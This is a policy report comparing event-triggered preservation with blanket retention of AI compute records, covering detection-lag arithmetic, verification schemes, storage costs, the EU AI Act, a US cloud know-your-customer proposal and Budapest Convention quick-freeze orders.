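# Event-triggered preservation versus blanket retention of AI compute records

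## Two rules for keeping AI compute records

An AI compute record is any stored record of what AI chips did. Some are only a line in a billing system with the customer's name, the number of chips and the number of hours. Others contain the code, the training data, the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), users' prompts and the model's answers. Data centres routinely produce these records because their operators have to send invoices and find faults. Governments took an interest later, because training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and often months of running time, and a law or treaty about such models is hard to enforce unless someone can check afterwards how the models' owners used the chips.

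Deleted records can't be checked, but holders have good reasons to delete them, because records take up storage and can reveal trade secrets and private conversations. Two competing rules cover how long holders should keep them. Under blanket retention, the holder keeps all records of a given kind for a fixed period, whether or not anyone is under suspicion. Under event-triggered preservation, the holder deletes records on a short schedule but must freeze those that still exist once a defined event occurs, usually someone coming under suspicion. Criminal investigators and civil courts have used freezes for more than twenty years. AI compute is a harder case than most because its records vary so much in size and in what they reveal, and because a forbidden training run may leave no victim to complain.

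### Who produces the records

Compute records start with AI chips, whose performance counters tally the instructions they execute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists these counters among the sources a cloud company could use to work out how much computing a customer has done. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys designs for chips that would go further, reporting the compute a training run used, the links between the chips or their location in a form that outsiders could verify. Such chips would have to resist tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly states, which remains an open problem.

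The data centre's operator can observe from outside how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between the machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding purpose-built devices, including network taps that intercept the traffic between chips. It calls the party whose compute use is in question the prover and the party that checks it the verifier, terms that also work for domestic law. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an operator could also keep a registry of what its chips did, detailed enough to rerun part of a workload in a data centre that both sides trust.

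The cloud provider knows who is paying for the chips, and the developer who rents them holds the code, the data and the finished model. Often the two are the same company or close partners. When a company trains models on its own chips, the prover holds the evidence about itself, which matters a good deal for any rule that relies on the holder to keep that evidence.

Heim and colleagues sorted the records by what a cloud provider can see, drawing on privacy policies and on interviews with providers in late 2023 and early 2024.

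| Kind of record | Examples | Does the cloud provider already collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes, though customers can falsify much of it |
| Billing | Chips requested, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the service healthy |
| Single machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do |
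| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No, by design |

The last row is workload content. The other rows are usage metadata, which covers who used which chips, when and how much, but not the content processed.

### What the records reveal, and how much room they take

Metadata is enough to calculate the most computing a customer could have done, which is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed and the hours of use. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a US executive order of 2023 (since revoked), would occupy around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Few customers rent that much, so a billing system alone can identify those who do. With data on power and traffic, software can also guess the type of work. Classifiers distinguished ten model designs with 95% accuracy on a research data set of over 3,000 workloads.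 Heim and colleagues doubt that this accuracy would carry over to commercial data centres, where software and hardware vary more, and they add that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator. Metadata cannot show which model ran, on which data, or whether a required safety test took place, so a verifier needs the content to check those things.

Records of content take up far more space than usage metadata. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing companies that serve language models, has the server log the scores behind each choice the model makes, which comes to about a kilobyte for every token (a word or fragment of a word). Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, assume that one chip of the H100's generation can produce 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, a busy chip would fill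 about 170 gigabytes a day. If the same chip also wrote a 100-byte line of usage metadata every minute, the metadata would take up 144 kilobytes a day, less than a millionth as much.

The records differ just as much in sensitivity. Baker and colleagues point out that prompts and training data may include medical files or a state's classified intelligence, and that an AI company creates a risk of leaks just by storing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that in some futures, the information needed to re-run a workload could be as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons. Cloud providers' terms of service let them open customer data only with permission, to keep the system running, or under legal compulsion. Usage metadata is less sensitive, but Heim and colleagues warn that some measurements taken inside a machine could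 expose details of the customer's data.

A commitment can partly substitute for a record's content. It is a signed cryptographic hash of the record, a short string that anyone can recompute from the record and that no longer matches if a single character has changed. Its length does not depend on the size of the record, and *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) builds whole audit trails from such fixed-length pieces. The prover keeps the records, and the verifier can hold the commitments without learning what the records contain. However, a lost record cannot be reconstructed from its commitment.

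### The parts of each rule

Four choices define each rule: the baseline window, the trigger, the scope of the freeze and who holds the data. The two rules differ on all of these except who holds the data.

The baseline window is how long records are kept when no one has asked for them to be preserved. Under blanket retention it is long, typically months or years. For example, according to *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to keep automatic logs for at least six months and specified documents for ten years. Neither duty covers the exact model version, so an inspector in year eight might have the documents but no model to test. Under event-triggered preservation the window may be weeks or less, and Baker and colleagues mention "perhaps days" as one option for sensitive data. In some systems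 it is close to zero. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) describes pipelines of AI models and tools that, for speed, discard or move intermediate results before an outside party could inspect them.

Under event-triggered preservation, the duty to preserve records starts with a trigger, such as an order from a regulator, a whistleblower's report or a power reading that does not fit the declared workload. The rule's effect depends heavily on how much evidence a trigger requires. Baker and colleagues would let ambiguous findings set off a closer investigation of the particular facility or staff in doubt, and the duty to preserve could reasonably start on equally weak evidence. Blanket retention needs no trigger for keeping records, but it may need one for reading them. Heim and colleagues expect that providers would often hold records internally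 and hand them over only in response to a warrant or similar legal demand.

The scope of the freeze determines which customers, chips, dates and kinds of record it covers, and whether it includes future records. A freeze on one account misses a second account that the same developer opened under another name. Blanket retention sets its scope in advance by kind of record, so it covers every customer.

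The last choice is who holds the data. In most designs it is the prover or its cloud provider. In the scheme of Cankaya and colleagues, the verifier receives only hashes, and the prover must store all the hashed data for as long as the agreement requires. Baker and colleagues also consider leaving prompts with the customers who own them, who would produce them on request.

### When a record survives

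A freeze saves only records that their holder has not yet deleted, and cryptographic commitments do not remove this limit. In Alimoğlu's protocol, a commitment fixes what a machine's owner claimed to have computed, but a checker also needs the input, the output, the surrounding context and the policy for comparing results. The check is impossible if any of the four is lost, so each commitment carries its own retention interval. If nobody serves the data within that interval, the result is "UNAVAILABLE", and the protocol cannot distinguish a refusal from a network failure or a mistake by the checker.

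Let R be the baseline window and L the detection lag, meaning the time between a violation and the moment someone suspects it and has the records frozen. The record survives if L ≤ R. Let F be the cumulative distribution of lags, so that F(x) is the share of violations with a lag of x days or less. The share of violations still documented at the time of the freeze is then F(R). The same formula applies to blanket retention, with a larger R.

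Suppose, for illustration, that lags follow an exponential distribution with a median of 90 days, so F(R) = 1 − 2^(−R/90). A 30-day window then keeps about 21% of cases, a 180-day window 75%, and a 365-day window 94%. Long windows do well here because very late discoveries are rare under an exponential distribution. Under F(R) = R/(R + 90), an equally hypothetical curve with the same median but a longer tail, a 365-day window keeps only about 80%.

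| Baseline window | Exponential lags (invented) | Long-tailed lags (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21% | 25% |
| 180 days | 75% | 67% |
| 365 days | 94% | 80% |

Documenting 99% of cases would take about 600 days on the exponential curve and more than 24 years on the long-tailed one. The required window therefore depends on the tail of the distribution, and the commonly quoted median lag is a poor guide to its length. Nobody can yet estimate that tail with confidence for breaches of AI compute rules, because there are few such rules and even fewer known breaches.

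There are three reasons to be cautious about the formula. The lag includes the time needed to obtain an order, so if an inspector becomes suspicious on day 80 and needs two weeks to get one, a 90-day window will have closed. F also counts only violations that somebody eventually suspects, and a violation that nobody suspects never triggers a freeze. The most awkward problem is that F may change when R does, because a prover who knows that logs are deleted after 30 days has a reason to keep a violation hidden for 31.

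The condition L ≤ R applies to each day's records separately, so the early records of a long violation can disappear while the later ones survive. Suppose, in another invented example, that the baseline window is 90 days and a developer carries out a forbidden training run over 100 days. An inspector notices it on day 160 and freezes the records the same day. The records from before day 70 are already gone, but those from days 70 to 100 remain. Without the freeze, those would also have been gone by day 190.

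When records survive for only 30 days of a 100-day run, they may provide much less than 30% of the evidence. If the run used 2 × 10^26 operations at a steady pace, the surviving records account for 0.6 × 10^26, and a developer required to report anything above 10^26 could cite them to claim it had stayed under the threshold. The same problem arises when a developer splits a run among several cloud providers, a form of evasion that Heim and colleagues expect. Each provider sees a modest job. The run looks suspicious only when someone adds the jobs together, and by then the first provider may have deleted its records.

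### Conduct that is still going on

If the inspector had noticed on day 60, while the run was in progress, no records would have been lost under the 90-day window. More generally, a freeze on ongoing conduct preserves the last R days of records, however long ago the conduct began, and if it covers future records, it also preserves new evidence every day. If the first freeze is too narrow, the inspector can issue another. Because the chips are still running, a verifier can also measure their power draw or interview the staff who run them. In an extreme case, Baker and colleagues suggest, the verifier can demand that the prover switch off the cluster during the inquiry.

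When a very long violation is still under way, only the records of its opening phase may be lost before a freeze, and with them, perhaps, the evidence of who ordered it. The success of freezes in such cases is therefore weak evidence of how well they would work against a training run that ended last spring. The owner of a finished model can copy and use it for years, while the records that would prove how it was made keep ageing.

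### What each rule costs

Storage seems to be the smallest drawback of blanket retention. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that storing a year of a large data centre's outgoing text would come to under 1% of the centre's cost. Exposure is a bigger problem, because an archive of everyone's workload content is a constant target for thieves and holds the secrets of many customers who did nothing wrong. Such an archive is also hard to reconcile with data protection law and with the "zero data retention" options that some AI companies offer to clients. Encryption and storage in the owner's own country reduce the risk of theft, but they offer less protection against the government that set the rule. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that hardware monitoring of large AI projects could also be used to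 surveil individuals who use the same hardware for legitimate purposes, and O'Gara and colleagues fear that careless designs could suppress lawful activity.

Event-triggered preservation avoids most of this, because ordinary customers' data is deleted on schedule and only a suspect's records are kept longer. Its drawback is that no records remain for a share 1 − F(R) of violations. A prover that holds its own records also learns from a freeze that it is under suspicion, and may destroy them first. Under blanket retention, a gap inside the retention period is itself a breach, but under a short window, scheduled deletion is a lawful explanation for a missing record. That explanation is often true, and a verifier has no easy way to know when it is false.

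These burdens are much greater for workload content than for usage metadata. A year of metadata is cheap to store and reveals comparatively little, but even a month of workload content is a large archive of other people's confidential information.

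## What AI verification proposals and AI laws would keep, and for how long

Proposals for verifying AI compute usually describe in some detail which records a prover should make, but not when it may delete them. The periods they do give range from "perhaps days" to the whole life of an agreement. The most closely related laws set periods of six months, two years or ten years, but for records of other things. Applying the condition L ≤ R to any of these proposals or laws requires knowing what must still be in storage when an inspector asks for it.

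### Snapshots of a model in training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a government could find out, months later, whether a company or another state had trained a model in breach of agreed rules. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The design relies on the fact that a chip helping to train a large model always holds some of the model's weights in memory, and that the training data and settings almost completely determine those weights.

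1. At random moments the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, pauses the chip and copies the slice of weights in its memory. The timing has to be random, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.
2. The copy goes into the developer's own storage. The firmware computes a hash of it and either writes the hash into a part of the chip that only the firmware can change, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
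3. The developer stores a transcript of the whole training run: the data in the order in which the model saw them, the settings, and full copies of the weights at intervals, known as checkpoints.
4. Inspectors pick some of the developer's chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. The developer loads the transcript into a small computing cluster that both sides trust. The cluster reruns chosen stretches of training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results with the stored weights, allowing for small differences that the hardware causes. If the transcript leads to the snapshot, the inspectors can test the run against the rules without seeing the raw data.

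Shavit points out that a snapshot is useless on its own, because inspectors cannot tell from one slice of the weights how many other slices there were. The developer must therefore keep the hash, the snapshot it was computed from, and the transcript of the run that produced both until the inspection. It needs a transcript for every run on every chip that inspectors might choose, not only for its large runs, because without one nobody can tell whether a slice came from a frontier model or a student project. In this report's terms, this is blanket retention of workload content by the prover.

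Developers keep their transcripts until the verifier has inspected them, with no fixed time limit. In Shavit's worked example, the verifier aims to catch a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, so the first checkpoint of a 100-day run must last at least 130 days, and longer if the rerun takes time. Each chip in the example takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so it has about a 95% chance (1 − e^−3) of holding at least one from any 30 days of training.

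Regular inspections can deal with late discovery without a long archive or a freeze. If they catch violations, they limit the detection lag, so a short retention window is enough. If an inspection misses a violation, the developer may delete the transcript, and a whistleblower who comes forward a year later can point only to hashes.

Such a miss is quite possible, because nobody has yet shown that a check on transcripts can resist a developer who knows the true run and would spend more than it originally cost to disguise it. Shavit suggests having the chip log a hash of the planned data and settings before training starts, so that the developer cannot later write a transcript to fit the snapshots. However, reinforcement learning produces some of its training data during the run, so there is no complete plan to hash beforehand. Many chips already on the market lack the necessary security features.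 Firmware also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from climate modelling, so Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt.

### Registries of chip use

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes verification that starts from the data centre instead of the chip. The verifier reruns some declared jobs to check part of the operator's registry. The operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

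The argument depends on a complete registry. By Heim and colleagues' estimate, a data centre with 60,000 H100 chips could perform about 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the registry accounts for 90% of the chip-hours in each quarter, the remaining 10% could hide a secret run of 10^25 operations per quarter, or 4 × 10^25 in a year. If the operator has deleted the registry for one quarter, the whole 10^26 is unexplained, and the verifier gets the same result as if the chips had spent the quarter on a secret project. A developer can also spread a run over many months, so the registry must go back at least as far as the longest run the rule is meant to catch.

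Such a registry is mostly usage metadata, so the operator can easily keep it for years. But without the code, data and weights needed for a rerun, a registry entry is only an unverified claim by the operator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers a method that needs no record of the workload. Inspectors would check, for example, that groups of 128 chips have fast links among themselves but very slow links to everything else. Such a group can serve a finished model to customers but can't efficiently join a large training run. If someone gets around the limit, however, there is no log from which to work out what they did.

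*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a more modest registry that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, could set up in about a year. Twice a year, cloud providers would report how much computing each large customer had bought, based on cluster allocation logs, billing records and usage measurements. They would multiply chips, speed and hours as before, and correct for the share of capacity in use. A provider that can't measure that share may assume a default or estimate it from power consumption.

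Reporting every six months requires a baseline window of at least six months, because an auditor needs logs from the first day of the period to check the reported total. A provider that deleted its logs after 90 days could support only the second half of its report. To catch customers who split their work among providers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to fight fraud. Each provider would need to have kept its logs for the same months.

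Current US law requires few of these records. Avellar and Grunewald note that export record-keeping rules do not cover lists of the chips at a site, except at data centres with a special approval called Validated End User status, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Even with a good inventory, someone has to inspect the machines. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas bearing serial-number stickers.

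### Five ways to store sensitive data

A verifier needs a job's inputs to rerun it, however sensitive they are. Baker and colleagues address this problem in an appendix with five options, which the parties to an agreement could combine. The appendix covers only the risk that stored data leak from the company being checked, since other measures, such as a trusted cluster, would keep the verifier from reading the data.

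| Option | What an investigator would find a year later |
|---|---|
| Exempt customers who own little data and accept their assurance that they comply | The assurance |
| Let data owners keep their own logs and submit them on request | Whatever the owner chose to keep |
| Store the data for a short period, perhaps days, especially if no discrepancy appears | Nothing, unless something looked wrong within days |
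| Store the data securely, for instance encrypted or in the owner's own country | Everything, if the holder cooperates |
| Store only a small sample that the verifier can trust to be random | A fraction of the records, probably without the one in question |

The exemption relies on the fact that a company would need an impractical number of accomplices to pass off a large violation as the work of many small customers. The verifier could also check the identities of a few customers to see whether they really are small. Baker and colleagues concede that small customers might not notice if the company answered them with a slightly smaller model than it claimed, which would distort any estimate of how much computing the company had used.

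Larger organisations are better placed to keep their own logs, so Baker and colleagues see the second option as a complement to the first. The second option also puts evidence outside the suspected company's control, which helps if the company later destroys its own copy. However, the owner of the data may have taken part in the violation.

The short storage period amounts to event-triggered preservation with an automatic trigger. Baker and colleagues suggest it mainly for data in which no discrepancy has been found, which implies keeping the data longer if one has. On the invented lag curves of the previous section, records kept for seven days would document 5% of violations on one curve and 7% on the other. Those curves have a median lag of 90 days, but software might need only minutes to compare a declared workload with a power reading. A short storage period is therefore reasonable for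 violations that software can detect immediately, but nearly useless for those revealed by a defector, a lawsuit or a leaked model.

A prover could keep a random sample by storing only records whose hash falls within a certain range, but it could also manipulate the sample by making tiny changes to an input, such as an image, until the hash fell where the prover wanted. Baker and colleagues think it more feasible for the verifier to choose blindly among hashes that the prover has already handed over. Even then, a sample is better for showing that violations were common than for proving a particular one. A company that keeps 1% of its traffic will retain about ten of a thousand forbidden prompts, but probably none of three.

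### Network taps and commitments

A verifier that chooses among hashes needs a source of hashes it can trust. Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping the cables that connect an AI data centre to the outside world. A device on the cables would hash incoming prompts and outgoing answers, and send only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter, which passively divides a beam of light, would give the prover a copy of what the verifier receives, so the prover could check that nothing else was sent.

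The prover stores the plaintext prompts and answers. When the verifier later challenges a hash, the prover looks up which conversations it covers and loads them into a secured facility, which replays the computation and hashes the result. If the new hash matches the original, the verifier accepts that the data centre did that work. Repeated challenges limit the time that the chips could have spent on undeclared work. The agreement's negotiators would decide how long the prover must be able to answer challenges.

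Once the plaintext is gone, the only known way to recover it from its hash is to guess the message, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Cankaya and colleagues feared that a verifier might use this method to spy on the prover, so they calculated how well it would work. A chip built for Bitcoin mining can compute about 5.2 × 10^20 hashes a month. If each message carried a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could hash every possible message in advance and read all the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend at least ten tokens per message.

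If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, ten steps allow 10^30 different messages, and the mining chip would need about 160 million years to try them all. The precaution against a prying verifier reading the traffic therefore also prevents an honest verifier from recovering it after the prover has deleted it.

The verifier can still use the commitment to authenticate a copy from elsewhere, such as one saved by a customer or taken by an employee. The verifier hashes the copy and checks whether the result matches, which works only if the copy is exact and includes everything that went into the original hash. The commitment also shows that some data passed through the cable at a certain time, but not whether the data were harmless text or part of a stolen model.

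The amount of traffic each hash covers affects what the prover can safely delete. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a hash that covers 150 network frames (the units in which the cable carries data), with one token in each frame. If the first answer is 120 tokens long and the second 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. A provider that deletes the second conversation at the customer's request can no longer prove the first. If each hash covered a month of traffic, deleting a single conversation would make the whole month uncheckable. Using one hash per frame would avoid this problem, but for 100,000 chips the verifier would have to store up to 200 petabytes of hashes a year, while the prover would store 1,260 petabytes of plaintext.

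Besides the plaintext, the prover has to keep the index that links conversations to hashes and, if the data centre encrypts its internal traffic, the keys. For an exact replay, it also needs the random seeds, the software versions and a record of which requests the chips processed together.

A prover might try to save space by storing only the prompts and regenerating the answers when challenged. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to an exact replay, including random sampling, the grouping of requests into batches and variation in the order in which chips add numbers, and consider all six solvable. However, regeneration requires the same model, so a prover that deletes a version can no longer prove what that version wrote. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* reports that 22 models from three providers went out of service a median of about 16 months after release,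 though a provider may keep the weights of a model it no longer offers.

A newer model is a poor substitute for a lost one. In the same paper's tests, a hosting company's recommended replacement for one model gave the opposite decision from the original in 19 of 50 cases. That figure probably overstates the effect of changing models, because the two ran with different length limits and reasoning settings.

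The proposal by Cankaya and colleagues has not yet been implemented, and it covers only traffic at the data centre's outer boundary. Exchanges among chips during a training run stay inside that boundary, and the group is working on separate taps for them. Until those taps are in place, a developer could train a forbidden model without creating any commitment to it, as long as the weights stayed in the building.

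*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes a network in which strangers lend their machines to run AI models. Each model comes with an audit contract that includes a hash of the model's weights, the software settings, the steps for an appeal and how long the machine's owner must keep evidence. The owner knows in advance when deletion is allowed, and auditors know how long they have to request evidence. This is a small improvement on leaving the period to negotiators, though someone with something to hide can wait for the fixed date to pass.

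### What storage would cost

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data for a month would add "on the order of 0.01%" to the cost of running the model. They assume that a 2-terabyte solid-state drive costs $90, lasts a year and holds each batch of data for a month. The drive can therefore store twelve batches, so storing a byte for a month costs 90 / (2 × 10^12 × 12) = 3.75 × 10^−12 dollars.

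The computing estimate assumes a model with 70 billion parameters that needs two operations per parameter for each token. The model runs continuously on an H100 chip that rents for $2 an hour and performs 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, which comes to about four cents per million tokens. At two bytes per token, processing one byte costs 1.96 × 10^−8 dollars. Dividing the first figure by this one gives 0.019%.

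The original calculation assumes that the holder needs new drives for each year of storage, so the cost rises in proportion to the retention period. If drives last five years, however, five years of storage cost no more than one purchase of drives. Cankaya and colleagues also report that a 28-terabyte hard disk cost about €500 in early 2026. At $1.20 per euro, that is about $21 per terabyte, less than half the $45 in the older estimate. Hard disks are slower than solid-state drives, but this hardly matters for an archive.

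| Storage period | Solid-state drive, $45 per terabyte | Hard disk, $21 per terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.019% | 0.009% |
| One year | 0.23% | 0.11% |
| Five years, new drives every year | 1.1% | 0.55% |
| Five years, drives that last | 0.23% | 0.11% |

If disk prices tripled, the most expensive hard-disk case would rise to about 1.6%. Baker and colleagues assume a chip that never pauses, which does not bias the result in their favour because it makes computing look cheap and storage expensive by comparison. The table leaves out backup copies, electricity and security staff.

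The cost of storage depends more on what the record contains than on the price of disks. Bare text needs only two bytes per token. The plaintext in the network-tap design is a hundred times larger, because each token is sent in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes, which the hash also covers. Storing a year of this plaintext for 100,000 chips would take about €22.5 million worth of hard disks, or about 1.5% of the cost of renting those chips at $2 an hour. Cankaya and colleagues think better data management could cut the volume by orders of magnitude. *IMMACULATE* uses a log of a kilobyte per token for its audits, which would take five times as much space and cost nearly 8% of the rental price.

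Training records look affordable when estimated the same way. Suppose a developer saves a 10-terabyte checkpoint every hour during a 90-day run on 60,000 chips. The checkpoints would total 21,600 terabytes and fill about $460,000 worth of hard disks, while renting the chips would cost $259 million. Even if the developer bought new disks every year, five years of storage would cost less than 1% as much as the run. Cost is therefore a serious objection only to very detailed logs of everyday use.

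### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is an appealing model for compute records because it is binding law with definite retention periods. However, its record-keeping duties apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, mainly because of their use, for example in hiring, credit scoring or policing.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Providers, the companies that build the systems | Design the system so that it can log events automatically | The lifetime of the system |
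| Article 18 | Providers | Keep technical documentation, quality-management documents and the declaration that the system complies | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Article 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers, the organisations that use the systems | Keep the automatic logs under their control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |

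Article 12 of the EU AI Act ensures that logs exist but sets no storage period. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the holder to keep them for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, including data protection law, provides otherwise.

None of the four provisions has started to apply. An amending law, the digital omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and the later one to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

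Even when they apply, these duties will produce logs meant to help trace risks and monitor a system in operation, not records of what chips did. A log from a recruitment tool might show when the tool assessed an applicant, but it need not show which chips the tool ran on, where they were or what else they ran that day. Most of a training run takes place before there is a system to log, and an undeclared model that never reaches a customer in the EU would normally generate no such log.

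The closest reference to chips is in the ten-year documentation, which must describe the computing resources that the provider used to develop and train the system. An inspector in year seven could therefore read how much computing the provider claims to have used, but might have no evidence left to check the claim against. The Act does not require the provider to keep the billing data, power readings or allocation logs behind that figure, and these articles do not require a cloud company that rented out the chips to keep its own.

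The Act is still a useful precedent because it sets a separate retention period for each kind of record and gives the provider and the deployer the same minimum. For some systems, two parties will therefore hold logs of the same use, and neither can delete every record of it alone. A rule for compute records could likewise require both the cloud provider and the developer to keep usage metadata.

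### The US proposal for cloud customers

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the US Bureau of Industry and Security and published in the Federal Register on 29 January 2024, would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), providers would also have had to report transactions with foreigners that could result in training a large AI model capable of assisting malicious cyber activity.

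Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, another law firm's summary, gives the retention period for customers' identity records as at least two years after the account was last used or closed. Unlike the periods in the AI Act, this one starts when the customer's activity ends, so the provider cannot delete the records while the account is in use. If a customer rented chips for a three-month training run and then left, the records would last at least two years from the departure. This helps against late discovery, because a developer could not use up the retention period by prolonging the run.

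The clause covers only a narrow set of records. Arnold & Porter (2024) list them as the identifying information of foreign customers and the people who ultimately own them, the material the provider used to check that information, and how the provider resolved any discrepancies. The list does not include chip-hours, allocation logs or power readings. If an investigator became suspicious 18 months after a customer had left, the provider could say who the customer was and, if it had filed a report at the time, that a large training run had been likely. It might have no records of how many chips the customer used or for how long.

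The Bureau took comments until 29 April 2024 but did not issue a final rule before the Biden administration left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the clause on AI training, while the identity checks rested on a separate order from January 2021. The rule would have been separate from the export control regulations (Nixon Peabody, 2024), which did not directly cover access to chips through the cloud as of July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the Bureau the power to regulate such access. The audits of cloud customers' computing that Avellar and Grunewald propose would depend on new restrictions of that kind, or on conditions that the Bureau attached to export licences for chips.

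## Quick freeze orders under the Budapest Convention

Most AI proposals and laws leave open how an investigator would freeze records in an emergency, but criminal law has a standard procedure. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, requires its members to let investigators order a company or person to preserve stored data before anyone has permission to read it. About 80 states belong to it, including the United States. The treaty's term for this power is "expedited preservation", commonly known as quick freeze.

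The drafters also discussed requiring service providers to collect and keep traffic data for a fixed period, which would have been blanket retention. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the commentary that accompanies the treaty, they left this requirement out because they could not agree on it. The Convention therefore provides for event-triggered preservation but sets no baseline retention period.

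### Preservation without retention

The Council of Europe distinguishes data preservation from data retention by whether the data already exist. Preservation protects stored data from loss or change, while retention means keeping data as a system generates them, building up a store for the future. A quick freeze order under the Convention can require only preservation.

An order therefore achieves nothing if the data are missing, and the Explanatory Report gives several reasons why they might be. The company may never have recorded them accurately, or a data protection law may have required it to delete them before anyone realised they mattered. A business that charges a flat rate may have no reason to record how much each customer uses.

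AI has a version of the flat-rate problem. A cloud provider that bills by the hour has to count chip-hours, but a developer that trains models on its own chips doesn't need to count them for billing. Its operators may still log chip use to find faults, but they can delete those logs as soon as the faults are fixed.

The Convention also does not require companies to build new tools to capture short-lived data, such as the model weights in a chip's memory during training. Without a separate duty to take snapshots like those in Shavit's design, an investigator would usually find only the checkpoints the developer had chosen to save.

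### What an order under Article 16 does

Article 16 covers every type of stored computer data, including business records, so it could apply to billing records, chip allocation logs and saved checkpoints. A preservation order goes to whoever possesses or controls the data, which may be the suspect, the suspect's cloud provider or a company that keeps its files on someone else's machines. The order must specify the data, so it cannot require a provider to keep everything about all its customers.

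Investigators can use quick freeze orders only for a specific criminal investigation or proceeding. The offence need not be a computer crime, because the Convention covers electronic evidence of any crime. A breach of AI compute rules would qualify only if national law made it a crime, so a regulator seeking an administrative fine would have to rely on another law. The Convention would also be of little use against a government that had broken a verification treaty, since few governments would open a criminal investigation into their own secret project.

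The holder must keep the data intact for as long as necessary, up to 90 days, while the authorities seek legal permission to obtain them. Members may allow renewals. The United Nations' newer cybercrime convention has the same 90-day limit. The 90 days run forward from the order, not back from it.

A quick freeze order requires the holder to protect the specified data from change or deletion. Despite the name, the holder does not necessarily have to lock the data, and customers may keep using their files as long as that protection is in place. The Convention leaves the method of preservation to each member.

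Because a freeze discloses nothing to the police, it can have lighter safeguards than a search. The Convention calls for safeguards such as independent supervision where appropriate, and the Council of Europe explains that the safeguards needed for interception "need not apply equally to preservation". National law may let police or prosecutors issue the order without a judge. Article 16 gives a particular risk of data loss as a reason to act quickly, but it sets no minimum level of suspicion against the person whose data is frozen.

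The holder must also keep the order secret for a period set by national law, so that the suspect doesn't learn of the investigation and destroy other evidence. This works when the holder is a third party, such as a cloud provider, but not when the holder is the suspect. When the holder can't be trusted, the Council of Europe considers search and seizure safer than an order the holder could disobey. If investigators suspect a developer of training a forbidden model on its own chips, this advice would favor a search. A freeze order would suit the companies that supply the developer with power, network connections or extra chips.

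An order does not cover data that the holder has yet to create. If a forbidden training run is still in progress, a freeze saves the logs to date, but the provider can delete tomorrow's logs on the usual schedule. Articles 20 and 21 provide for real-time collection, but only of traffic data and the content of communications, which do not include chip-hours or power readings. An investigator could instead send a new order before each baseline window closes, for example every 29 days if the provider deletes logs after 30. This would build a complete record from the start of the first window, but a court might object to repeated freezes that amounted to continuous surveillance.

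### Following a trail through several companies

A message on the internet often passes through several companies, none of which can identify the sender on its own. Each holds some traffic data, which the Convention defines as data about a communication's origin, destination, route, time, size, duration or type of service. Article 17 requires members to make preservation possible regardless of how many companies carried the message. A company that receives an order must also quickly disclose enough traffic data for investigators to identify the other companies and the path between them. Investigators must take another legal step to obtain the rest of the data.

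The Council of Europe describes three ways to freeze data along a chain of companies. Investigators can obtain a separate order for each company, which may take too long. They can obtain a single order and serve it on each company as they identify it. Or each company can notify the next one of the order.

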